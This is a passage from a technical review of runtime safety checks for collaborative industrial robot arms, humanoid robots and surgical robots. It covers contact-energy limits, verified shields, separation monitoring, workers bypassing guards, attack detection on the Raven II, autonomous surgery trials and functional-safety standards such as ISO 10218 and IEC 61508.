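A trapped hand has to absorb a blow that would push a free hand away. The limits do not all protect people equally. Thumm and colleagues allow 2 J for a wedge-shaped tool against a free hand, four times the limit for a blunt surface. This is probably because the blunt limit comes from the standard and is based on pain, while the wedge limit comes from experiments on skin injury. Contact within the wedge limit could therefore still hurt.

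ISO 10218 also has a reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, the arm in the table has 0.13 J of energy, which is above the limit for the face. Thumm and colleagues note that heavy arms can exceed the force limits in this mode and that the mode permits only blunt surfaces. Some arms stop when they detect contact, but too late to soften the first blow much. Stopping mainly limits how long and how hard the arm presses afterwards.

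Separation monitoring and force limiting can also work together. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), the arm slows when a person comes within 1.58 m and stops when the person's head comes within 0.85 m. The rule is stricter for the head than for a hand because the head is more vulnerable.

### A verified shield for arms near people

Thumm's shield applies the method used for fail-safe trajectories in cars to robot arms. Matthias Althoff worked on both. Every 6 ms, the shield checks the next part of the intended movement together with a braking manoeuvre along the same path. If the arm cannot touch the person before it has stopped, the movement may proceed. If contact is possible, the shield checks whether the arm could trap a body part and whether the arm's energy is below the limit for that type of contact.

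The arm could trap someone against a table or wall, or between two of its own links. The shield rules this out if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on that part of the arm is moving away from the surface. Checking only the closest point would not be enough, because one end of a link can move away from a table while the other moves towards it.

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people performing five tasks in the workspace of a stationary arm, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the arm would have completed beside them under different checks. The table gives the results for a sharp tool:

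| Check | Movement completed | Average check time | Proof of safety under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 0.09 ms | Yes |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 0.12 ms | No |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% | 0.15 ms | Yes |
| Shield that treats every contact as trapping | 82.3% | 0.36 ms | Yes |
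| Full shield | 92.5% | 0.41 ms | Yes |

The fixed zone did badly partly because every task was right next to the arm. In a cell that people seldom enter, it would disrupt the arm's work much less. The people in the recordings also could not react to the arm, but this seems to have made little difference. When a person worked beside the real arm, the arm completed 93.7% of its movement with the shield and 55.9% with the check that prevents all contact.

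The researchers also measured the force of 100 trapping contacts against a test device, five for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None exceeded its limit. These results support the energy calculation but provide little evidence about how well the system detects people, because the researchers entered the position of the simulated body part by hand.

In the tasks with people, a motion-tracking system supplied their positions. The proof assumes a known bound on the tracking system's errors and delays, and that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s. It also assumes that people don't cause a harmful contact by their own movement, because the energy limit counts only the arm's speed. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s has 0.77 J of kinetic energy, more than the limit for a blunt contact, so people could hurt themselves by hitting a stationary arm.

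### Gains and failures of dynamic monitoring

Bajrami and colleagues measured a 9% productivity increase in their two factory cells. A camera recorded where people walked over several shifts. Software then replayed their movements against the protective fields that would be safe for the cell and recommended the one that would lose the least working time. In one cell, this reduced the protective distance from 1.74 m to 1.44 m.

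The smallest field is not always the most productive. People enter a small field less often, so the arm stops less, but it must also move more slowly because it has less room to brake. With the values in the worked example, reducing the distance from 1.72 m to 1.42 m would lower the arm's top speed from 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s.

The camera never controls the arm. An engineer reviews the recommendation and tests the new field before anyone uses it, so a camera error can reduce productivity but cannot make the cell unsafe. The field therefore doesn't respond to changes during a shift. Bajrami and colleagues cite a laboratory method by Scalera and colleagues that adjusts the zones continuously. It reduced task time by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method and 60.8% compared with a static one. These are best cases under ideal sensing, while the 9% comes from only two cells, whose full data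 are confidential.

Bricher and Müller used cameras and learned models to directly adjust a robot arm's speed. The arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same part. With the best model, it finished more than 15% sooner than with a laser scanner and up to 35% sooner than at a constant safe speed. The test involved one person and one task, repeated ten times for each model.

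The measurements also show why such a system is not ready to replace the scanner. Estimates of body position became less reliable when objects hid part of the person, and at a distance of 6 m some depth errors exceeded 0.5 m. In certain poses, one model did not detect the person at all. The formula's allowance for position error cannot cover this failure because it requires a position estimate.

Bricher and Müller also set the allowance at the average error plus one standard deviation. If errors followed a normal distribution, about one in six would exceed it. A true upper bound would increase the protective distance and probably reduce the time saved. They describe the work as a feasibility study and do not present the system as certified or ready for use.

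*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* considers cells where other robots and automated vehicles also enter the workspace. If the software could tell them from people, the arm would not have to slow down every time one entered. But software that mistook a crouching worker for a vehicle would allow full speed, a risk that the laser scanner avoids. The designer can require positive evidence that an object is a machine, such as a signal from the vehicle that matches its measured position, and treat everything else as a person.

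### Learned controllers, dangerous tools and walking robots

Engineers usually measure contact forces for set positions and speeds before an arm goes into service. This works when the arm repeats the same path. A learned controller may take a different path each time, including one that traps a hand in a position nobody measured. The system then has to check for trapping during operation, as Thumm's shield does. The shield treats the controller's output only as a goal and verifies each small movement towards it.

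A sharp tool lowers the speed at which contact is acceptable. With an edge that could trap a hand, the arm in the earlier table would be limited to 0.10 m/s. Contact with a welding torch or a running saw is unsafe at any speed, so limiting the arm's force cannot protect people. The cell needs a guard or a protective distance, and the distance must include the reach of sparks or flying fragments. The cell must also maintain that distance until the tool is harmless, since a saw blade can keep spinning after the arm has stopped.

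*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that cutting power makes a walking robot fall, so the emergency stop in that study keeps the motors on while the robot comes to a halt. Existing machinery standards cover the parts that detect a person and trigger the stop, but not how a legged robot carries it out.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes keeping the robot in states from which a balancing controller can reliably bring it to a stable posture. These states are like the recoverable region in Simplex, except that a neural network learns the boundary. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that a learned stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting states. In states where it fails, the paper argues, forcing the robot to stay upright can be worse than a controlled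 fall.

A robot that could fall over also needs a larger protective distance. One that is 1.3 m tall could hit someone more than a metre from its feet, so the distance has to include the robot's height unless engineers can show that it won't fall. A narrow aisle may not have room for the extra distance.

### What accident records show

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators, more than 95% of them in manufacturing. It reports 27 to 49 accidents a year but names 2007, which is outside that period, as the year with the fewest. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites an analysis of injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The analysis found that severe finger injuries, including amputations, were common in accidents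 with stationary robots, and that pinching was one of the most frequent causes. These findings fit the very low energy limits for trapped hands.

These figures do not give an accident rate because they do not include the hours people spent near robots. They also do not separate fenced arms from those with speed and separation monitoring, or show how often the safeguard was switched off when an accident happened.

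### Why people bypass safeguards

For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 workplace safety experts in Germany on how common tampering was and examined about 200 machines to find the reasons. The best-known result is a tampering rate of 37%, but later accounts differ on what it measures. An announcement on the website of DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies it to stationary industrial machines, while KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies it to protective devices. The rate is an expert estimate and covers machinery in general, not just robots.

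The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The fall from 37% doesn't prove that tampering has become less common, because the two surveys used different samples. The insurers recruited the later respondents at trade fairs, in journals and through social media, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

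In the newer survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting among the tasks for which people most often bypass safeguards, and just over half named set-up and repair. These tasks often require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves. DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* reports that some maintenance was impossible without bypassing a safeguard. Special operating modes can let people do such work safely, but not every machine has suitable ones.

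How often people defeat a safeguard also seems to depend on its type. In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked gates, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers. These devices get in the way less, but the difference might also reflect how easy each type is to defeat. Managers also have an influence. Where they tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23% elsewhere, and 37% of respondents reported an accident caused by tampering, compared with 18% elsewhere.

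A safety limit that interrupts work gives people a reason to bypass it. Suppose passers-by enter a robot arm's protective field 40 times in a shift, and each entry stops the arm for 20 seconds. The cell loses more than 13 minutes, although nobody may have been in danger. A worker who turns the scanner away recovers that time immediately, while the accident the scanner was meant to prevent may never happen. Unnecessary stops can therefore lead to missed hazards, even if the scanner detects every hazard when it is aimed correctly.

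This is a good argument for adaptive limits, because there is less to gain from disabling the scanner if the arm slows down for a passer-by instead of stopping. In the newer survey, 72% of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", which include cameras that distinguish people from machines, as a way to prevent tampering. No other measure was chosen by more respondents. The survey collected opinions about what would help and did not test whether such safeguards reduce tampering.

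An adaptive limit can also make tampering more dangerous. An arm that can never exceed 0.25 m/s stays slow if someone disables its sensor, but an arm that normally runs at 2 m/s when the area is clear could then run at that speed beside a person, with 64 times the kinetic energy. The designer should therefore make the arm slow or stop when it loses the sensor signal. To detect a scanner that someone has turned away or covered, the system can check that a fixed post still appears at the expected distance.

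## Surgical robots: motion limits where stopping can do harm

A factory arm can avoid injuring people by keeping away from them or touching them gently. A surgical robot has to grip and cut the patient, so its check cannot treat contact as a sign of danger. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, so the primary controller is usually a surgeon, who generally understands the operation far better than the software that checks the commands.

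If a check freezes the instruments while they are touching nothing, the patient is unaffected, but a frozen instrument that is holding back an organ pulls on it as the patient breathes. Withdrawing the instrument could tear tissue in its jaws, and opening the jaws could release a vessel that the surgeon had pinched to stop bleeding. The best fallback depends on what the instrument is holding, which the robot's joint sensors do not measure. Cutting with an electric current is easier to stop safely, because switching off the current prevents further burning without moving anything.

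### Limits built into the robot

The Raven II is an open-source research robot with two cable-driven arms. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues describe its safety functions, which they consider typical of surgical robots. The arms follow the surgeon only while the surgeon presses a foot pedal. Releasing the pedal engages the brakes and disconnects the console. Before sending a command to the motors, the software compares the commanded electrical current with a fixed maximum, which limits how hard the motors can push. If the current is too high, the software stops sending its watchdog signal, and the loss of that signal triggers an emergency stop.

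In keyhole surgery, another limit protects the point where the instrument enters the body through a tube called a trocar. The shaft has to pivot around this point, because moving it sideways would pull on the abdominal wall. A rigid instrument can therefore only tilt in two directions, rotate, and slide in and out. *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that enforces the limit with a formula that gives the permitted movement directly, so no optimiser has to search for it. The robot grasped and pulled back bowel in a model, in removed tissue and in live pigs, and the shaft always stayed within a millimetre of the pivot. This limit depends mainly on the robot's own geometry, for which the software has accurate data.

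Limiting the force on tissue is hard because a pull that muscle tolerates could tear a vein. One fixed maximum would be either too high for the vein or too low for work on the muscle. Friction in the cables also makes the force at the tip differ from the force at the motor. To adapt the force limit to the tissue, the system must measure force at the tip and correctly identify what the instrument is touching.

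### Software boundaries around tissue

A virtual fixture is a software boundary that guides or restricts an instrument. A guidance fixture keeps the instrument near a planned path, and a forbidden-region fixture keeps it out of an area such as the space around an artery. The robot can either push back against the surgeon's hand with a force the surgeon can overcome or block the movement completely. Engineers also call virtual fixtures active constraints, and *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (2026) applies them to instruments that the surgeon holds directly.

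*Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) argues that the formulas behind virtual fixtures usually contain abrupt jumps and lack a formal safety guarantee. It instead uses a control barrier function for a procedure in which an endoscope carries the cutting tool. A barrier function normally relies on a model that is difficult to derive for a robot pressing on soft tissue, so the paper's filter limits only the commanded velocity and leaves the motors to a separate controller. The safety guarantee holds only if that controller reliably follows the commanded velocity.

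A simple filter of this kind, with a constant α of 5 per second, lets the instrument approach the boundary at up to 20 mm/s when it is 4 mm away and up to 5 mm/s when it is 1 mm away.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) adds a filter of this type to a learned suturing program. Once the robot begins a stitch, the filter keeps the instrument inside an ellipsoid so that the robot cannot pull the needle away violently and tear the tissue. A separate detector flags situations unlike those in the training data, and the filter is a backup in case the detector misses one. It is a sensible backup because it needs only the instrument's position. But the filter guarantees only that the instrument stays inside the ellipsoid, which a person defines, and a badly placed ellipsoid could still allow a harmful pull.

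### When the tissue moves

Surgeons often plan from a scan taken before the operation, but organs shift when the patient lies differently or the surgeon lifts them. Suppose a forbidden region based on the scan extends 3 mm from an artery. If the artery then moves 5 mm towards the instrument, it lies 2 mm outside the region, and the filter would allow the instrument to cut it. If the artery moves 5 mm the other way, the boundary is 8 mm from it and may keep the instrument away from tissue that the surgeon needs to reach.

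The boundary therefore has to follow the tissue, and any tracking error moves the boundary too. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmark tests in which the best software located surgical instruments from unmarked video with errors of 2.6 to 3.0 mm. When part of the instrument was hidden, the errors were 5.4 to 12.4 mm. Soft tissue is probably harder to locate because it has no fixed shape. A 3 mm error would use up the entire margin in the example, but widening the margin to 12 mm could forbid much of the area where the surgeon has to work.

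Widening the forbidden region around an artery when the camera loses sight of it is a cautious choice that works if the lens is dirty. But if blood from the artery is blocking the view, the surgeon has to reach the artery immediately, and this is when a wider region could do the most harm by keeping the instruments away.

Even perfect tracking would not solve the problem of the fallback. If breathing moves the artery 5 mm to either side every four seconds, its highest speed is about 8 mm/s. When the artery is coming closer, the filter has to subtract this from the allowed approach speed, which leaves 12 mm/s at a distance of 4 mm. At 1 mm the result is −3 mm/s, so the instrument has to retreat. Retreating is harmless if the jaws are empty but may injure the patient if they are holding tissue, which the barrier function does not take into account.

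By comparison, the age of the image matters little here. In 50 ms, the artery moves at most 0.4 mm.

### Predicting what a command will do

The Raven II's fixed current limit is the same regardless of what a command will do to the arm. The same current can be harmless in one position and cause a sudden jump in another. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues therefore built a detector that simulates each command before the motors receive it. Surgeons had advised them that a jump of more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds was unsafe.

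The robot has one millisecond for each control cycle, so the detector saves time by modeling only three of the robot's seven joints, the ones that mainly determine the position of the instrument's tip. A prediction takes 0.011 ms on average. The detector compares the predicted motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed with thresholds from 600 normal runs, and raises an alarm only if all three are abnormal. For the joint that slides the instrument in and out, the model's average error was 1.3 mm, which is larger than the jump it has to detect. The detector can still work because it looks at the change within a single cycle, which is hardly affected by an error that builds up slowly.

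The researchers simulated 3,286 malware attacks that changed either the surgeon's inputs or the commands to the motors. Not all of the attacks caused a dangerous jump.

| What the attack changed | Check | Unsafe cases detected | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs (1,925 runs) | Prediction | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands (1,361 runs) | Prediction | 99.8% | 11.8% |
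| | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

Prediction detected many more of the dangerous commands than the robot's own checks did, and it could do so before the arm moved, while the robot's checks often responded after the jump. Prediction also caused more false alarms. If one command sequence in a thousand were dangerous and the rates for changed inputs held in real surgery, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for every real one. The rates might not hold, because the harmless cases in the experiment were also attacks. But the thresholds came from only two recorded movement paths, so a surgeon who works faster might trigger more alarms.

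After an alarm, the robot either holds an earlier safe position or makes an emergency stop. The same paper lists an unwanted halt in mid-operation among the harms an attacker could cause. A detector that stops the robot in one harmless case out of eight could therefore cause this harm without any attack.

The position of the check also matters. The Raven II's software tested commands before passing them on, so malicious software could change them after the check. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues recommend checking commands at the last point before the motors, but the small processor there was probably too weak to run the simulation, so they suggest dedicated hardware. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) is a later study of the problem.

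### Limits that depend on the step of the operation

Whether a movement is correct can depend on the step of the operation. Opening an instrument's jaws is correct when the surgeon wants to release a needle, but during a transfer between instruments it drops the needle. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) argues that a safety monitor therefore needs to recognise the current step, and can then anticipate some failures early enough for the surgeon to avoid them.

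Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, tested this with two neural networks in sequence. The first recognises the surgeon's current gesture, such as pushing the needle through tissue, from the positions and speeds of the instruments. The second looks for errors typical of that gesture. The data came from 39 recordings of suturing on a bench model and 115 simulated runs in which the Raven II moved a block, many of them with artificial faults. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1.

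| Task | Monitor | F1 score | Average time of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | Uses the gesture | 0.76 | 57 ms after the error began |
| | Ignores the gesture | 0.72 | 221 ms before |
| Moving a block | Uses the gesture | 0.88 | 1,693 ms after |
| | Ignores the gesture | 0.73 | 457 ms after |

Knowing the gesture made the monitor more accurate but slower. Computing took two or three milliseconds, so most of the delay came from recognising the gesture. The delay also varied widely. For suturing with gestures, its standard deviation was over a second, so many warnings came far too late to prevent anything.

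The monitor was not accurate enough to block a surgeon's movements. Even when given the correct gesture, the best network for suturing errors detected 76% of faulty movement samples and wrongly flagged 27% of correct ones. Many of the errors were also minor, such as needing a second attempt to position the needle. Yasar and Alemzadeh analysed recorded data, so they did not test whether warnings help or distract surgeons.

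If a robot chose its limits based on the surgical step it recognised, misidentifying the step would give it the wrong limits. The first network identified 84% of suturing samples correctly on a bench, where there is no blood or smoke. A car has the same problem if it misidentifies the road class, but an operation moves to a new step every few seconds.

### Robots that operate without a surgeon's hand

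Learned programs can now carry out parts of an operation. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one on the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal. The program completed the task without human intervention on all eight gallbladders, which came from dead pigs and were not in its training data.

The system has two learned parts. One plans in words and gives instructions such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the other turns them into movements. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 gallbladders. Some demonstrations began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, so the system could learn to recover.

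The planner also corrected mistakes during the tests. In one case, the clip applier was heading for both tubes, and the planner redirected it to one. This resembles a runtime check, but it does not test every movement against a fixed limit before the robot moves. Both parts learn from demonstrations, so an anatomy missing from the data could cause them to fail together. The project page describes no separate safety check, but the robot may still have had one.

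Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Dead tissue also does not bleed or move with breathing, although the system still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood. The lack of unusual anatomy may be the bigger gap. *ImitateCholec*, a dataset for the same steps, contains only gallbladders that people had dissected beforehand so that the duct and artery were clearly visible. Its makers excluded about 10% for reasons such as the artery branching or crossing the duct. A robot could easily clip the wrong tube in such cases, and a program trained on such data would never have seen them.

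Yee and colleagues then moved to live animals, recording surgeons as they removed the appendix from four rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. They went on to train a program that used two robot arms to operate on four more rabbits. It completed three of the four operations, including the cut with electric current. The surgeon had to tell the program which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognise the phase failed with the endoscope used on live animals.

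The current switched on only when five conditions held: the program's request exceeded a threshold, the request occurred twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, someone had armed the system, and the operator's interlock permitted it. The first two conditions depended on the learned program, so they filtered out brief errors but not a persistent one. The third did not check what was between the jaws. The surgeon was therefore the main protection against cutting the wrong tissue.

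Approving a learned program from recorded data can be risky. In the same study, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in simulation and found that those that copied the recorded movements more accurately tended to behave less safely when they controlled the simulated robot, for example by pushing the shaft away from its entry point. A small error in a demonstration is harmless, but a robot that acts on its own errors can drift into positions that no surgeon demonstrated.

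Another program can detect such drift. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on successful runs. It learns how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands and raises an alarm when the real image differs too much. The researchers tested it on 20 kinds of failure in four tasks, two in simulation and two on a research version of the da Vinci robot. With the camera on the instrument, it detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. When they repeated the training four times, the detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false alarm rate 4.7%.

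Alarms came an average of 0.98 s after the failure began. An instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels about 2 cm in that time, so the detector can stop a mistake from continuing but cannot replace a limit that acts within milliseconds. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, using only successful runs, so the guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures.

### What the US injury reports contain

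The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used software to analyse the text of 14 years of these reports. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* describes this as the most comprehensive source and gives totals for 2000 to 2013 of 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, from an estimated 1.75 million operations. From 2007, the rate of reported injuries and deaths was fairly stable at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

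The most common specific problem was a burnt or broken piece of an instrument falling into the patient, in 14.7% of reports. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5%, unintended activation of an instrument for 8.6%, and system or software errors for 5.0%. A check on commanded movements could probably prevent some of the unintended activations, but it would not prevent pieces from breaking off.

In 7.3% of the reports, or nearly 800 cases, the team finished the operation without the robot, and in 3.1% the team restarted the system. The team can therefore fall back on hand-held instruments, but switching to them takes much longer than a control cycle. An emergency stop should leave the robot's instruments in a state from which people can safely remove them.

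More recent figures cover single specialties. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 events in reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021, including 304 hardware failures during surgery. These counts can't be converted into a risk per patient without the number of operations.

MAUDE is a poor basis for estimating how safe the robots are. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, but doctors and patients report voluntarily, and nobody knows how many events go unreported. As *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains, a report means only that a device may have caused or contributed to the harm. A death during robotic surgery may be due to the disease, the surgeon, the robot or a combination. Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had about twice as many reports per operation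 as gynaecology and urology, but this may be because those operations themselves are riskier.

The database also makes it hard to judge whether a runtime check was right to stop the robot. A stop that prevented an injury may appear in the report as a malfunction that interrupted surgery, just as an unnecessary stop would. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the command the check refused and a recording of what the instrument was holding.

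### When the surgeon and the check disagree

The first argument for letting the surgeon overrule the software is that the surgeon may have better information. A surgeon can see that the artery has moved, or may decide to enter a forbidden region because the vessel inside it is bleeding. The surgeon is also responsible for the patient, which is hard to justify if software can veto the treatment. The error rates support letting the surgeon overrule any check that has to interpret tissue or gestures, because blocking 27% of correct movement samples would make suturing nearly impossible.

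But some disagreements end before a person can respond. A dangerous jump on the Raven II takes one or two milliseconds, while people need a couple of tenths of a second to react. A fault or an attacker may also have changed the surgeon's command on the way. A surgeon's override would be useless in such cases, and if malicious software could trigger it, the software could bypass the motion limits. Surgeons also make mistakes, such as gripping too hard or working with an instrument out of view.

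In some recent designs, the safety filter has final control over the robot's motion. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines the commands of a person and an autonomous program, then applies the safety filter to the result, so neither can bypass it. *RoboAssist* (2026), a humanoid assistant that hands objects to a surgeon, has three safety layers with increasing authority to intervene. The first regulates its walking speed near the surgeon, the second can interrupt a handover, and the third is an independent supervisor that monitors the whole body. Such authority is easier to justify for an assistant outside the patient, because a delayed handover usually does less harm than a collision.

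Another option is to require the program and the operator to agree. In the rabbit operations, the current flowed only when the program requested it and the operator permitted it. Requiring agreement works well when doing nothing is safe for the moment, but it fails when the patient is bleeding, because either one can prevent the instrument from moving.

It seems most reasonable to give the software final authority over some limits and the surgeon over others, depending on what each limit is based on. The software can always enforce limits on sudden jumps, motor current and sideways force at the entry point, because it measures these reliably and a surgeon has hardly any reason to exceed them. The surgeon should be able to cross a boundary around an artery, because it depends on an estimate of the artery's position that may be wrong by several millimetres. The console could first resist the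 movement, then require a deliberate action, such as pressing a second pedal, to continue.

Because that override loosens a safety limit, it should apply to only one boundary, for a short time, and leave the jump and current limits in force. The robot should also record each use together with the video. If surgeons override a boundary in every other operation and the recordings show the artery nowhere near it, the boundary is wrong. If it isn't changed, surgeons would learn to press the pedal without looking, much as factory workers bypass a guard that keeps interrupting them.

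## How functional-safety standards classify a runtime check

Functional-safety standards set separate requirements for protective mechanisms, because a manufacturer needs to know how often software will fail before letting it overrule a surgeon or a planner. IEC 61508 distinguishes the machine, the ordinary control system that runs it and the safety-related system that protects people from it. Its definitions also appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety systems, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A safety function must achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Under these definitions, the primary controller belongs to the ordinary control system, and a runtime check performs a safety function if people's safety depends on it. A filter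 that only makes a robot's movements smoother does not perform a safety function, because it addresses no particular hazard.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2019) explains. Informative annexes only give guidance. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026. A robot maker that follows this edition can now presume that it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

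### A separation monitor, from hazard to test

The factory arm in the earlier example moves at up to 2 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to brake, and needs a protective distance of 1.72 m. The hazard is that the arm strikes or traps a worker who walks into the cell. The safety function is to stop the arm before anyone who comes within the protective distance can reach it.

ISO 13849 grades such a function by whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed and whether they could avoid it. Serious injury and frequent exposure lead to performance level (PL) d if people can usually get out of the way, and to PL e, the highest, if they cannot. ISO 10218 sets a default of PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, which a separation monitor triggers, according to IBF Solutions. A designer can choose another level after a more comprehensive risk assessment. If the two standards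 differ, ISO 10218 takes precedence, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the first part of ISO 10218:2025.

Both PL d and SIL 2 require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the industrial controls maker KEBA, lists three ways to meet the new edition's minimum: PL d with a category 3 design, in which no single fault disables the function; SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates one fault; or SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

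At 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, a cell that runs 6,000 hours a year would have one dangerous failure in about 376 years on average, and a thousand such cells would have between two and three a year. This limit applies to the whole chain, so the rates of its parts are added. If the scanner contributes 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the drives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the limit. Engineers calculate the total from component data because demonstrating a rate of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence from operation alone would take almost seven million hours without a failure.

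A dangerous failure harms nobody until someone comes close to the arm. But if people enter the protective field 40 times in an eight-hour shift, as in the earlier example, someone enters every 12 minutes on average. The monitor therefore has to detect its own faults and stop the arm quickly.

The response time is part of the safety function too. If the factory replaces the scanner with one that is 60 ms slower, a person covers another 10 cm and the arm another 12 cm before braking starts, so the protective distance grows to 1.94 m. ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. The safe state is a standstill, and the robot can keep its power on in that state if a safety function checks that it does not move.

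Next, the engineer has to show that the monitor is independent of the software that plans the arm's movements, usually by running it on a separate safety controller that the planner can neither reprogram nor delay. Two channels within the monitor also need protection from common-cause failures, which disable both. If each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and 5% of those failures affect both, shared causes alone disable the monitor at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds KEBA's figure. ISO 13849 has a checklist that awards points for measures against such failures, such as separate cables and different technologies, and a design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

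Finally, engineers test the installed function, for example by disconnecting a channel or walking towards the moving arm with a test object. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of test. For a stopping function, engineers repeat the stop several times on site and check statistically that the results stay within the limit. A learned function that detects people needs a large test database, whose size depends on the target failure rate.

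### What the failure rate leaves out

Suppose the factory replaces the scanner with a camera and a learned person detector that misses one entry in 10,000. At five entries an hour, the detector would miss a person 5 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, more than 1,100 times KEBA's limit for dangerous failures. To meet that limit, it could miss only one entry in about 11 million. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 34 million test entries without a miss.

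Yet the calculated failure rate might not include these misses, because it mainly counts random hardware failures, such as a broken sensor, and in these misses every component works as designed. IEC 61508 addresses design errors through requirements on the development process. Those requirements suit software that engineers write from a specification better than a model that learns from data.

ISO 21448 covers this gap for road vehicles. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise because a working system has limited performance or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A typical case is a camera that misclassifies a wet road as dry. The standard has no integrity levels. Developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they know and test for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they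 have justified. A check against wrong perception has to satisfy both kinds of standard, because its hardware can fail and its perception can be wrong even when nothing has failed.

### How the standards compare

| Standard | Scope | Grade | Timing | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry | SIL 1 to 4 | Designer specifies a response time for each safety function | Specific to each hazardous event |
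| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of machine controls | PL a to e | Designer specifies a response time for each safety function | Usually a standstill |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their cells, excluding medical robots and public places | Default PL or SIL for each safety function | Measured stopping time and distance | Protective stop, with or without power |
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles | ASIL A to D, with ordinary quality management below A | System must handle a fault before it can cause a hazardous event | Specific to each safety goal |
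| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards that occur without a fault | None | Depends on the traffic situation | Depends on the traffic situation |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | No SIL or PL of its own | Informative equations for stopping performance | Several stopping functions, in an informative annex |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for all medical devices | None; the manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk | None | None prescribed |

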